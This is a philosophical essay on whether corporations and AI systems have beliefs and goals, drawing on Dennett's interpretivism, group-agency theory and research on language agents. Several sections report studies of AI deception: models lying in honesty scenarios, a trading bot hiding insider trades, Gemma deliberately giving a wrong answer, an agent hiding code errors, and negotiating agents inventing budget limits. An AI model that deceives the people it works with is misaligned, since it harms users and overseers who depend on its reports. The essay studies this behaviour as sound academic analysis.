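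List and Pettit could accept everything Ludwig says about the treasurer and the engineer. An account of roles shows how a firm acts, as an account of neurons shows how a person does, and neither has to rule out an explanation in terms of beliefs. Pettit and the philosopher Frank Jackson have argued that explanations at different levels can complement each other, and that which one we want depends on our purpose. But Ludwig's account weakens the indispensability argument. If talk of roles explains as much as talk of a corporate mind, and at similar length, List's first premise is false. Talk of roles may well explain that much about one vote on a filter. It is less obvious that it can for the airline's fares, because nobody outside the company knows which roles were involved or what the people in them thought.

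Ludwig has also argued from holism, the view that each attitude depends on many others for its content. A person who believes that sales will fall must know what money, customers and shops are, and has many other beliefs about them. It is debatable whether a company has a network like this, or only isolated positions that its staff understand on its behalf. A large company's records, plans and dealings with the world give it far more connections than Dennett's thermostat has, so it ranks well above the thermostat on his scale, but some way below the people who work for it.

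### Useful fictions

The remaining option is to say that corporate agents are fictions. Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, rejects three versions of this idea, which correspond closely to the objections above. Group agents are expressive fictions if talk of their agency is metaphorical, as Quinton thought talk of a group's mind was. They are pragmatic fictions if the agency we ascribe to them really belongs to one or more individuals, as a car's apparent agency belongs to its driver. They are theoretical fictions if a theory of the social world can do without them.

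The discursive dilemma counts against the first two. When no director thinks that the firm should install the filter, it is hard to say whose belief the metaphor describes, or which person really holds the belief. Tollefsen adds that calling the ascriptions metaphors only postpones the question, because we would still want to know why these metaphors are so useful in research and in court. According to the *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry *Collective Intentionality*, few philosophers in this field are fictionalists, partly because holding organisations responsible, as in the lawsuits against tobacco companies, seems to presuppose that they literally have intentional states. This reason is weak on its own, since the practice might rest on a mistake, or might just be a convenient way of making someone pay.

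The view that group agency is a theoretical fiction is the hardest to refute, because its defenders can admit that describing groups as agents is useful and explain why. Moen (2023) argues in *Groups as fictional agents* that group agency can be a useful fiction, but that the real agents are individuals and that studying how they interact within a group undermines the case for real group agency. To answer Moen, Pettit needs something like List's first premise, and the evidence for that premise varies from one organisation to another.

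Tollefsen's recent work offers a different explanation of why the ascriptions are useful. Following the philosopher Victoria McGeer, she argues that ascribing attitudes helps to produce them as well as detect them. If Tollefsen tells a friend that she intends to start going to the gym with him, he will expect to see her there and she will feel some pressure to turn up or explain herself, so her announcement makes her more predictable. In 1999 the tobacco company Philip Morris began to present itself, to the public and to its own employees, as a responsible company that was "working to make a difference". Tollefsen is suspicious of the slogan's purpose, but she points out that such a story creates expectations, becomes part of the company's plans and departments, and changes what employees do. Critics who tell a less flattering story about a company can shape it too.

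So when analysts interpret a company successfully, this may be partly because they and many others have long treated it as an agent. A chess computer, by contrast, makes the same move whether or not its opponent thinks it wants to win. Because treating a company as an agent can change how it behaves, a successful prediction is weaker evidence that the company already had the belief ascribed to it. This is less of a problem for interpretivism, which asks whether a system's behaviour fits the attitudes we ascribe, not how it came to fit them. In *Groups as Agents* Tollefsen concluded that some organisations really are agents, and went on to argue that they may be morally accountable. Her 2025 article says that its explanation can remain agnostic about whether organisations really are agents, because the ascriptions may regulate only the minds and behaviour of individual people, who then act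 together as others have come to expect.

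## Do AI systems pass the same test?

Dennett's chess computer passed the test in 1971, but only within chess. Its programmers had fixed its only goal, so nobody could learn more about its goals by watching it do something else.

Later game programs became much stronger but stayed just as narrow. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point to AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. Its policy network plays at a high level by choosing each move directly from the current position, without looking ahead. A full description of this mechanism would be a huge list of numbers that look arbitrary, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts well. So there can be a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward a system that only reacts to its current input.

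Large language models also go straight from an input to an output. Trained on enormous amounts of text, a model continues whatever text it receives with words likely to follow. A language agent is a larger program built around a model. It keeps a memory, often has tools for running code or sending messages, and feeds the results back to the model until the task is done. This gives an interpreter much more behaviour to predict, because a user can set the agent almost any goal in ordinary language and then put obstacles in its way. But the goal may last no longer than the user's instruction, a problem the chess computer did not have.

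### The Valentine's Day party

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that language agents have beliefs and desires according to most leading theories of these states, including interpretivism. Their main example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to populate a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent starts with a short written biography covering its occupation, relationships and goals. The program then records everything the agent observes as sentences in a "memory stream". Because the stream soon grows long, the language model scores the memories for importance and selects those relevant to the current situation. It also draws general conclusions from them, writes a plan for the day, and revises the plan as things happen.

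One agent's biography included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident of the town, invited them, asked which activities they would like, and worked their answers into its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that an observer who didn't ascribe this goal to the agent would find little to unify its many conversations or explain why the party gradually took shape. They conclude that every viable version of interpretivism implies that language agents have beliefs and desires.

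The researchers wrote the goal into the biography, but a desire's origin makes no difference to how well it predicts behaviour. An employee whose manager tells her to organise a party may be just as determined as someone who thought of it herself.

A better objection is that a rival description predicts the same conversations. Perhaps the system only produces what would be plausible in a story about someone planning a party. An observer could test the two descriptions by changing the circumstances, as List and Pettit's observer did by toppling a cylinder. Suppose the café hosting the party closes that morning. An agent with the goal of a successful party should look for another room and tell the guests who have the old address. A system that only writes plausible scenes might do this too, but it might also fail to tell the guests, or write a scene in which the café is open after all. One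 successful party can't settle which description is better. But if the system did the sensible thing in every such case, the two descriptions would make the same predictions, and an interpretivist would have no reason to prefer the one that leaves out the goal.

The test also has to be stricter than asking whether people find a system easy to interpret. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people ascribe minds very readily. Viewers of an animated film saw pursuit, fear and escape in the movements of a few triangles and circles. Users of ELIZA, an early and very simple chatbot, credited it with understanding and empathy. Freire and colleagues call the tendency to perceive a mind behind human-like text "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. Interpretivists can accept all of this because they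 require successful prediction. A user who thought that ELIZA understood her troubles would have wrongly predicted that it would give her relevant advice.

The philosophers Cappelen and Dever point out that the impression of an agent soon disappears in a conversation with ELIZA but survives long conversations with a modern language model. Freire and colleagues reply that accuracy can decline over many turns, and that even consistent performance would not show that users' ascriptions are warranted, since it might only strengthen the illusion. The first objection counts against any interpreter whose predictions fail when accuracy declines. The second works only if successful prediction is not enough to warrant the ascriptions, and interpretivists hold that it is enough.

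### Beliefs that change with the prompt

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), three researchers at Google DeepMind, ask how to check whether a lie detector for language models works. This requires clear examples of models that deceive and models that don't. Whether a model deceives depends on its beliefs and goals, and the researchers adopt Dennett's view of what it is to have a belief.

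Beliefs, desires and actions form an "intentional triad", in which any two help an interpreter work out the third. This usually works with animals, because we can assume that they want food, safety and mates, and so can infer their beliefs from their actions. Researchers do not agree on which desires to ascribe to language models, or whether to ascribe any. The interpreter therefore has to work out both beliefs and desires from actions alone, and many combinations may fit.

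The beliefs are also easy to change. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini, Google's model, a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) telling it that it was Qwen, a rival model. Gemini then presented itself as Qwen, and the researchers found it very hard to make it stop by ordinary means. Strong evidence that it could not be Qwen sometimes worked, as did manipulative prompts. Prompts that told Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen, or to be some much less plausible character, did not have the same effect. The researchers therefore think the original prompt is better described as changing what Gemini believed about itself than as giving it a role to play.

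They got a very different result with scenarios from MASK, a set of prompts that other researchers designed to measure honesty. In one of them, the model is a secret service agent who guards documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that the documents were safe, which contradicted the information it had been given. But it wrote the answer like a scene from a thriller, describing the guard's posture and steady gaze. When the researchers told the model that it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself, it nearly always identified itself as Gemini. When they asked who would write prompts like these, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher or an engineer.

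Someone who has read both prompts can predict both conversations, so shifting beliefs do not make a model unpredictable. But they do limit what an interpreter can ascribe to it, since "Gemini believes that it is Qwen" predicts well in one conversation and poorly in almost every other. People change their beliefs when they learn something, but hardly anyone would change their mind about who they are because a stranger told them to. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2026) considers the related objection that a language model may give different users inconsistent answers and may be only a "stochastic parrot", which strings words together without understanding them. List treats whether AI systems have stable beliefs as largely an empirical question. He also extends his evidential realism to AI systems, so if ascribing agency to one is useful, that is at least good evidence that it really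 is an agent.

### Roles and goals

A model playing a character can seem to have the character's goals. In another scenario that Smith and colleagues discuss, the model plays a trading bot called Alpha, which receives a confidential tip. Company policy forbids trading on it. If the model makes the trade anyway, its boss asks whether it had inside information, which gives it an opportunity to lie. An observer might ascribe to the model a desire to make money and avoid trouble. But the model might instead be continuing a story in which Alpha has those desires, with no aim of misleading the real user.

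Having a goal and playing a character who has it are hard to tell apart because a convincing character is consistent. Someone watching an actor play Iago can predict his next scheme by ascribing spite and ambition to him, but this stops working once the performance ends. For a language model, an interpreter would need to change something outside the story, as Smith and colleagues did when they invited Gemini to stop role-playing, and see whether the supposed goal remains. This test is of limited use if a model plays Alpha in a system that makes real trades and nothing ever takes it out of the role. Ascribing Alpha's goals will then predict everything the system does, and an interpretivist could hardly call those goals unreal just because they began as part of a role.

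Smith and colleagues also borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that only wants to play in the garden may whine at the door, either because whining has worked before or because it expects its owner to form a false belief. If it keeps whining in the same way when the owner is plainly sceptical, habit is the better explanation. The same method can be applied to models, and it can refute the claim that a model intends to deceive. In one test, the user claimed to be building a biological weapon and asked a multiple-choice question, demanding a single letter as the answer. Gemma, another Google model, often chose a wrong letter, apparently to trick the user, but then explained that the answer was a deliberate attempt to disrupt the user's plan. A system that wanted the trick to work would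 not have revealed it, so Smith and colleagues think it more likely that Gemma was looking for a compromise between refusing and following the instruction.

Conversation alone gives an interpreter little evidence for attributing beliefs to a chatbot, because the chatbot's statements are its only actions. It can't do anything comparable to the defence lawyer's refusal to lend her client her house keys, which showed her real belief. An agent with tools comes closer, because its other actions can contradict what it says. For example, it might report that a program works but add code to hide the program's errors.

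### Which entity holds the beliefs?

So far "the model" and "the agent" have stood for several things. In Smallville, one language model, gpt-3.5-turbo, did the reasoning for all the residents. At a given moment, some of them had heard about the party and others hadn't. It would make no sense to say that gpt-3.5-turbo both knew and did not know about it. The model is a fixed set of numbers that many programs can use at once. The attitudes that predict its behaviour across all these uses are general, such as a belief that Paris is in France or a tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

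A single running instance, such as one conversation or one task, can have more specific attitudes than the model in general. The Gemini instance that had been told it was Qwen is a much better candidate for believing that it is Qwen than Gemini in general. But instances are often short-lived. If the user closes the conversation and no memory carries over, we have no later behaviour to check what the instance wanted.

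Beliefs can also be ascribed to the character a model plays. The guard under the White House believes that he works for the President, but Gemini's response suggests that the model treated the situation as fiction. An interpreter should ascribe beliefs to the guard to predict his next line, but needs to ascribe them to whatever is producing the guard to predict what will happen when the user says "stop". Most commercial models also have a default character, a helpful and honest assistant, which appears in millions of conversations. This character is much more stable than the guard, and it is the only one many users ever encounter.

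Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini ascribe the attitudes to the whole language agent rather than to any of these. They compare the model inside it to the cerebral cortex, which does most of the processing, while the files hold the agent's beliefs, desires and plans. The party example supports this view. The agent would probably have gone on inviting guests if the engineers had swapped in a different model of similar ability overnight and kept the files, but it would have forgotten the party if they had wiped the files and kept the model. For a commercial product, the whole also includes the instructions, tools and filters that the company has added and can change at any time, so a belief ascribed to the product on Monday may no longer help predict its behavior on Tuesday.

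Interpretivism permits more than one correct answer here. Dennett accepted that patterns can overlap, and a firm can believe something about a filter that most of its directors don't believe. But an interpreter has to distinguish between the entities. A tendency that the model shows in every setting is weak evidence about what one instance intended, and a threat made by a fictional character is weak evidence about what the product will do.

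### Agent or device?

Researchers have tried to turn the test into a calculation. Orseau and colleagues compare two ways of describing a system. A *device* is a rule that leads from inputs to outputs, while an *agent* has a goal and chooses its actions to achieve it. Each description assigns a probability to the behaviour that the observer has seen. If the observer starts out regarding the two as equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

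P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

Suppose an observer watches a system take ten actions, each of which had a probability of 0.9 under the agent model and 0.6 under the device model. The whole sequence then has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349, under the agent model and 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006, under the device model. If the two models were equally likely at the start, the probability that the system is an agent is now 0.349 / (0.349 + 0.006), or about 0.98. A modest advantage on each action becomes a large one over ten actions. In the terms of Dennett's dot pictures, recording the ten actions takes about 1.5 bits with the agent model and about 7.4 with the device model.

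The result also depends on the starting assumption. An observer who initially gave the system only a 1 per cent chance of being an agent would end up at about 37 per cent after the same ten actions. Even a high result does not mean that the agent model is good, because the calculation only compares it with one other model.

In practice, each side of the comparison averages over many models. Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. In the device models, each move depends on the triangle's last move and what is in the square ahead. In the agent models, the triangle heads for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. Each score in the table is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the models gave to the whole path, so a lower score is better.

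| What the triangle does | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, by hundreds of millions to one |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, by about 940 to one |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, by nearly 100,000 to one |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, by about 12 to one |

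The method still classifies the clumsy route as an agent's, because that balloon is hard to reach by accident. The random path shows the weakness of comparing only two descriptions. The method gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device, although both descriptions predict the path poorly.

Another path, on which the triangle appears to head for one balloon and then switches to another, bears more directly on language models. When the agent models had to keep the same goal throughout, they did much worse than the device models, scoring 92.1 against 64.5 (lower is better). When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change occasionally, the agent score improved to 30.3, better than the device score. Whether a system that takes on a new goal with each prompt counts as an agent may likewise depend on how much change the observer allows. Allowing too much would make the agent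 models so flexible that they predicted very little.

The experimenters could dictate the triangle's moves, so a person might have chosen even a path that the method assigns to a device. That is consistent with their aim, which was to measure which description serves an observer better, given the observer's assumptions and the behaviour alone. They also note that the difference depends on which descriptions are available. If any computer program counts as a device, a single program that simulates agents in general could be used to redescribe each agent as a device. The device description would then be longer than the agent description by at most the length of that program.

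### How much does a goal predict?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. MEG measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that the system pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end, and moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The hypothesis that the mouse wants the cheese doesn't specify how good it is at getting it, so the researchers consider every possible level of success. For each level, they model the most random behaviour that would achieve it, to avoid assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal. They then pick the model that best predicts what the mouse actually does. This model gives a probability of 0.8 to moving towards the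 cheese. Its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50, compared with ln 0.5, or about −0.69, for guessing by coin toss. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

The measure has some reasonable properties. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score, and a system always scores zero for a goal it cannot affect. More surprisingly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

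MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a simulated four-by-ten grid, where a program has to reach a goal square without being blown off a cliff. As they made the program act at random more often, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, the score for the intended goal fell even though the program still acted optimally, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the program was aiming at it. But when they searched for the goal that best predicted the program's behaviour, the score stayed high, because the program always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked as if it was aiming at those in particular.

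These experiments were small, and the researchers say that larger ones may be computationally intractable. The observer also needs to be able to try different behaviours in the system's environment, so past records are not enough. Scores depend heavily on what the observer decides to measure. If the possible goals include the system's own outputs, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score, because one can say, as with the lectern, that it wanted to do exactly what it did. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not tell us much. It would be more informative to score an agent on an outcome, such as whether the party happened.

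MEG is also limited because it compares a goal with random guessing, so it doesn't show whether a simple rule would have predicted just as well. A thermostat, for example, gets the maximum score for keeping a room at the right temperature if it reliably switches the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, and this is the only way to achieve that goal. Orseau and colleagues' method does compare the goal with a simple rule. An observer who wants to apply Dennett's test to an AI agent needs to know both how well the goal predicts what the agent does and whether a simpler description would predict it just as well.

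The goal may also fail to carry over to new situations. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a false goal can predict perfectly well as long as it coincides with the true one. They suggest that researchers might separate the two by intervening in the system's circumstances or by studying how it works inside. Later researchers have taken up these measures and begun to evaluate the goal-directedness of large language models. One paper that draws on this literature is aptly titled *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), since the observer has to choose the variables, the possible goals and the rival descriptions. But two observers who agree on these should get the same number, much as Dennett held that people choose whether to adopt the intentional stance but not how well it works.

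### Fifty servers and a hundred negotiations

*The Phantom Agent*, by Gervais and Nay, reports two experiments from 2026 that put language agents in more realistic situations to see whether they show the signs courts use to infer intent in people.

In the first experiment, an agent had to build a small web server that checks the identity of its users. While it worked, the experimenters' program introduced up to four kinds of failure: missing software components, files the agent had no permission to use, network ports already in use, and corrupted settings. The order and severity of the failures varied at random across fifty trials.

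The agent almost never just repeated a failed command. It tried other methods and often mentioned earlier failures in its notes. In some trials it gave up, but it never replaced the task with an easier or different one, so Gervais and Nay report a goal drift rate of zero. The agent finished the task more often when all four failures were present than when the failures were mild. Their explanation is that mild failures led the agent to patch its existing approach, while severe ones forced it to start again, sometimes in a different programming language. In several trials counted as giving up, the agent had written complete code that met the requirements but could not run in the damaged environment.

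The agent behaved like the cylinder robot that went around the barrier, but it faced more barriers and had more ways around them. Someone who attributed to the agent the goal of building a working server could have predicted that it would keep looking for ways to do so, but not which ones. No simple "when this happens, do that" rule would have predicted the change of programming language.

Fifty trials without any drift are weaker evidence than they may seem. Even if the trials were independent, the true rate of drift could still be as high as about 6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Gervais and Nay's account of the experiment gives no completion rates and doesn't name the model. The agent had also just received its goal as an instruction, and nobody tried to talk it out of the task. The result is therefore evidence that an agent can keep pursuing a goal through obstacles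 within a task. It doesn't address Smith and colleagues' worry that a different prompt would have given the agent a different goal, which it would have pursued just as persistently.

In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence. The buyer's instructions were to keep the cost down, preserve flexibility and get access to the source code. The seller's were to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a template or a list of tactics. All 100 negotiations ended in agreement, typically in fewer than half the exchanges allowed, and the contracts contained terms that were not in the instructions. The agents also misled each other without being told to. They opened with extreme offers, invented budget limits and claimed costs that did not appear in their instructions.

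Gervais and Nay call this strategic misrepresentation, which seems a fair description of the tactics. It is less clear whether the agents intended to create false beliefs. Human negotiators often claim to have a strict budget, and a model trained on human text may produce such claims out of something like habit, as the dog may whine at the door. One could test this by telling the buyer that the seller has already seen its real budget. If the buyer still insisted on the invented limit, habit would be the better explanation. The agents may also have treated the simulated negotiation as role-play.

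Gervais and Nay take the perfect rate of agreement as a sign of structured behaviour, but it also raises a question about the systems' goals. A buyer that cares only about its instructions should walk away from a bad enough deal. If some of the negotiations offered no deal that suited both sides, an interpreter who ascribed only the instructed goals would have predicted a few failures, and should now add a desire to reach agreement. If every negotiation offered such a deal, the instructed goals are enough to explain the result. We can't tell which goals to ascribe without knowing the range of possible deals.

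Gervais and Nay acknowledge that they tested only some aspects of autonomy, in controlled conditions, and that the results do not represent all AI systems. Another limitation is that Claude Code, an AI programming agent, designed and ran the experiments and did the preliminary evaluation, with little human guidance. Gervais and Nay present this as further evidence of how much such agents can do by themselves, but it also means that an AI system made the first judgement about whether another one had drifted from its goal. It would be useful for people to repeat the work with a named model and published data.

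### Borrowed meaning

Some critics would not be persuaded by even the best results of this kind. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, accepts that treating a language model as if it had beliefs can help predict what it will do, but denies that it has any intentionality of its own. Intentionality is the property of being about something. When a woman thinks "there is a dog in the yard", her thought is about a dog, and it means something to her. If there is no dog, she is mistaken. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is also about something, but only because people use it to tell the temperature, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken. Following the philosopher John Searle, Keshet calls the woman's intentionality *intrinsic* and the thermometer's *derived*, and argues that language models have only the derived kind.

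One of Keshet's reasons is how these models work. At each step, a model calculates a probability for every word or part of a word that could come next, and the program then typically picks one at random according to those probabilities. Keshet is right that picking at random is not the same as making a choice. But this description doesn't settle whether the system has beliefs, just as the Martians' physics didn't settle whether the stockbroker had any. Keshet accepts that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis, so a true lower-level description of a system can't be enough to show that the system lacks it.

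Keshet's argument from grounding is harder to dismiss. A model trained only on text has learned words only through their relations to other words, and has had no contact with dogs or yards. He thinks models that also process images and sound are only slightly better grounded, because text still dominates their output. An agent that builds a server has some contact with what its words are about, because its next step depends on whether the server starts. Perhaps such an agent has beliefs about servers but something less than beliefs about dogs. This would fit Dennett's view that a thermostat's states become more definitely about heat as it gains more connections to heat.

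Dennett's most direct reply to the distinction is that all intentionality is derived, including ours. In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), he asks the reader to imagine wanting to see the twenty-fifth century, which is possible only by hibernating in a capsule. To keep the capsule safe, the reader builds a robot around it that can find energy, avoid dangers and make its own plans. The robot's purposes derive from the reader's wish to survive. But on a familiar view of evolution, humans are also survival machines, which natural selection has designed to preserve their genes. Dennett argues that if the robot's intentionality is merely derived because it originates in someone else's purposes, then ours is derived too.

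A defender of intrinsic intentionality can answer that natural selection has no purposes to pass on. A designer means a thermometer to show the temperature, but nobody meant human eyes to see, so there may be nothing for our intentionality to derive from. Dennett accepts that selection has no mind, but thinks it still gives eyes and beliefs their functions, and that no further fact settles what they are about. If he is right, the fact that people designed a system, or trained it on their words, isn't enough to rule out its having beliefs, though it doesn't follow that language models have them. The same applies to companies, whose charters and accounts mean something only because people read them.

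Keshet also requires that an attitude mean something to the system itself. For an interpretivist, it is unclear what this adds once attributing the attitude successfully predicts the system's behaviour. Anyone who thinks it adds something will have to look for it outside behaviour, perhaps in consciousness or in the system's internal workings.

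## Does it matter what happens inside the entity?

Functionalists hold that it does. They identify a belief with an internal state that has the right causal role, so on their view two entities could behave in exactly the same way although only one of them believed anything. Interpretivists judge by the behaviour, and would have to say that both believe or neither does. Strohmaier gives a criterion for each view, and the two differ as follows:

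| | Functionalism | Interpretivism |
|---|---|---|
| An entity has an attitude if and only if | it has a state with the right functional profile | an idealised interpreter would successfully predict its behaviour by ascribing the attitude |
| What settles whether the cylinder robot wants upright cylinders | how the states of its processor cause one another and its movements | what it does when cylinders fall |
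| What its internal workings contribute | they make the ascription true or false | at most, indirect evidence of how it will behave |

A functional profile is a complete account of what causes a state and what the state causes. A functionalist might define the belief that it is raining by saying that there are two internal states, *x* and *y*, such that the sight of rain produces *x*, the discomfort of wet clothes strengthens *y*, and *x* and *y* together make the person pick up an umbrella. Here *x* is the belief and *y* is the desire to stay dry, but the definition doesn't use the words "belief" or "desire". Philosophers call this a Ramsey sentence. A real one would have to cover all the attitudes at once, because what a belief leads someone to do depends on what else they believe and want.

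This definition doesn't mention neurons, so it can apply to a company. Market research could produce a state in the company that, together with its aim of making money, leads it to open shops in Poland. A functionalist could call that state the belief that Poland is profitable, and the philosophers Bryce Huebner and Brian Epstein defend group agency on functionalist grounds. Both sides can therefore accept corporate agents, but they disagree about what makes something an agent. This disagreement matters most when an entity behaves like an agent but its internal workings give us reason to doubt that it is one.

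### A table of answers and a body without a brain

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine to show that behaving intelligently isn't enough to make something intelligent. His paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) begins with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Passing the test proves little, since people are easy to fool. (The secretary of the man who invented ELIZA, an early chatbot, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.) Block therefore considers a stricter standard that doesn't need a judge, on which an entity is intelligent if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to anything that anyone might type, even if nobody ever types it.

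Block imagines programmers with unlimited time. For every remark that could open an hour's conversation, they write a sensible reply, then a sensible reply to everything the other person could say next, and so on until the hour is up. A machine stores all of these conversations. Whenever someone types a message, it finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. The machine meets the standard, but it only looks up lines that the programmers wrote. Block concludes that it has no intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

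Nobody could build this machine. If a person could choose among just a million sentences at each of twenty turns, the table would need about 10¹²⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A strict interpretivist still has to answer the objection, because strict interpretivism defines what it is to have beliefs, and an impossible machine can still be a counterexample to a definition. In practice, though, any real system that converses well on almost any subject must be working out most of its answers in some other way, so its conversation is at least good evidence that it isn't a table.

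Block claims only that some kinds of processing, such as looking up every answer, rule intelligence out. He anticipates the charge that he is prejudiced in favour of brains like ours by describing Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films that we enjoy, but whose minds turn out to work on quite different engineering principles. He says it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that they aren't intelligent.

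*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour reveals its lack of intelligence, so there is no need to appeal to its internal processes. Its behaviour might give it away because the programmers finished the table before the conversation began, so the machine can't comment on a storm that has just started outside. Someone could connect it to a camera and extend the table to cover everything the camera might show, but the table would have to grow again for each new kind of contact with the world. An interpretivist could also say that the machine's answers express the programmers' beliefs, much as a letter expresses its writer's beliefs.

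This second reply also suits a case that the philosopher Christopher Peacocke aimed at Dennett in 1983. He imagined a human body with no brain, whose nerves are controlled by a radio receiver while a computer on Mars works out every movement. The body behaves like an ordinary person and is just as predictable from the intentional stance, but it seems to be a puppet. An interpretivist can answer that observers who take the stance have found a real agent and that only its location is surprising, since the agent is the computer, or the computer and the body together. The body's behaviour could reveal this, because it would collapse whenever something blocked the signal. But an observer would probably have to find the receiver before thinking of that test.

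Bruno Mölder, another interpretivist, admits that predictive success isn't sufficient, but argues that folk psychology, our everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires, limits what the stance applies to. In folk psychology, people have beliefs, but lecterns and bodies with empty heads don't. This excludes the puppet, but it makes internal facts matter again, because whether a head is empty is a fact about what is inside it. Also, companies and chatbots have no heads at all. If folk psychology covers companies because people habitually talk about what companies want, it may come to cover chatbots for the same reason, whatever goes on inside them.

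Block also doubts functionalism, so functionalists should be careful about relying on him. He imagines a body run by a crowd of tiny people, each doing the job of one part of a mind. Such a body could have states with all the right causal roles, yet many people find it hard to believe that it thinks. A company is also run by people, so anyone who doubts that Block's imaginary body thinks has a reason to doubt corporate minds on either criterion.

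### Does humanity want a warmer planet?

Some difficult cases for interpretivism are real. We can roughly predict what humanity will do by ascribing to it an intention to raise the global temperature, but humanity is not a group agent and has no such intention. Interpretivists therefore need a way to avoid counting humanity as an agent.

List and Pettit require more of an agent than a few correct predictions of its behaviour. Its attitudes must broadly track the facts and fit together, and its actions must follow from them. Humanity doesn't meet these requirements as an agent that wants warming, because it also closes coal plants. The failure would be clearer if someone invented a clean fuel that cost half as much as coal. An agent that wanted a hotter planet would keep burning coal, but most people would switch. Warming is a side effect of what billions of people do for other reasons. Behaviour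 alone is enough to show this, so the example is a weak objection to interpretivism, provided that interpreters look at enough behaviour.

Tollefsen adds Davidson's requirement that an agent engage in linguistic behaviour that others can interpret. This rules out humanity as a whole, which never says anything. Companies meet the requirement because they constantly issue statements, but so does Block's machine, which does nothing except produce sensible language. For the same reason, the requirement would do little to distinguish language models that have beliefs from those that don't.

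### Two committees with the same five members

Strohmaier gives an example that meets all these restrictions. It depends on a boundary between a group's behaviour and its internal workings. For a person, the boundary is roughly the skull. Groups have no skull, so Strohmaier proposes that what a member does counts as the group's behaviour only if it engages with something outside the group. For example, shelving books is part of a library team's behaviour, but the members' discussion of where the books should go is part of its internal workings.

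Suppose a philosophy department fills its committees by lot. It draws five names from an urn for the teaching committee, puts them back, and draws five again for the public engagement committee. By chance, the same five names come up both times. These five people make up two committees with different duties. Since no other people or things belong to either committee, whatever one does in the outside world, the other does too.

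Suppose the five email the department a text about teaching methods. An interpreter can tell that the teaching committee intended this and the public engagement committee did not, because the teaching committee signed the email. Now suppose the teaching committee decides to play a prank, and its members hide alarm clocks that will go off during lectures. Or suppose the public engagement committee invites everyone to the pub in an unsigned message from a general account. In these two cases, nothing in the outward behaviour shows which committee had the intention.

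An interpretivist can still appeal to what the committees would do in other circumstances. If the head of department threatened to fire the people responsible for the clocks, they would presumably explain that it was the teaching committee's idea. Strohmaier accepts this answer, since Tollefsen describes attitudes as dispositions of a whole system and this disposition could easily show. But Strohmaier insists that the interpreter may use only dispositions that could show in outer behaviour, because otherwise one could infer the dispositions from the inner workings and call the result interpretivism.

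Strohmaier then removes these dispositions too. An odd university rule lets each committee dissolve itself or the other merely by forming the intention to do so. At a joint meeting, a member announces that each committee hereby intends to end its own tenure, and both immediately cease to exist. The outcome would have been the same if each had intended to dissolve the other, and neither committee is left to ask. Someone could have interrupted the speaker halfway through and asked what was coming, so he adds a coin toss. The member now announces that each committee intends to end itself if the coin lands heads, and to end the other if it lands tails. Before the toss nobody can say which it will be, and after it neither committee exists. In the story, each committee ends up intending to dissolve itself. The five people in the room know this, but no outer behaviour of either committee, actual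 or possible, distinguishes it from the alternative.

Strohmaier considers four responses an interpretivist might give. The first is that there was only ever one group, but the teaching committee had duties that the public engagement committee lacked, and a thing can't differ from itself. The second is that no fact settles which committee intended what. Strohmaier replies that the members watched the coin land and would all give the same account. The third is to deny that the committees had any intentions, but they are ordinary groups that behaved rationally and expressed themselves in language, so a theory that excluded them would have few group agents left. Finally, the interpretivist could count the discussion at the meeting as behaviour. Strohmaier thinks this makes the view uninteresting, just as interpretivism about people would be uninteresting if it counted the firing of neurons as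 behaviour.

A functionalist can appeal to what happened in the room. Strohmaier suggests that for a state to be a group's intention, it might have to be causally connected to the group's representation of itself. The members think of the two committees separately, so each intention is linked to a different committee. He offers this only as a possible solution and admits that functionalists would need independent reasons for adding such a condition.

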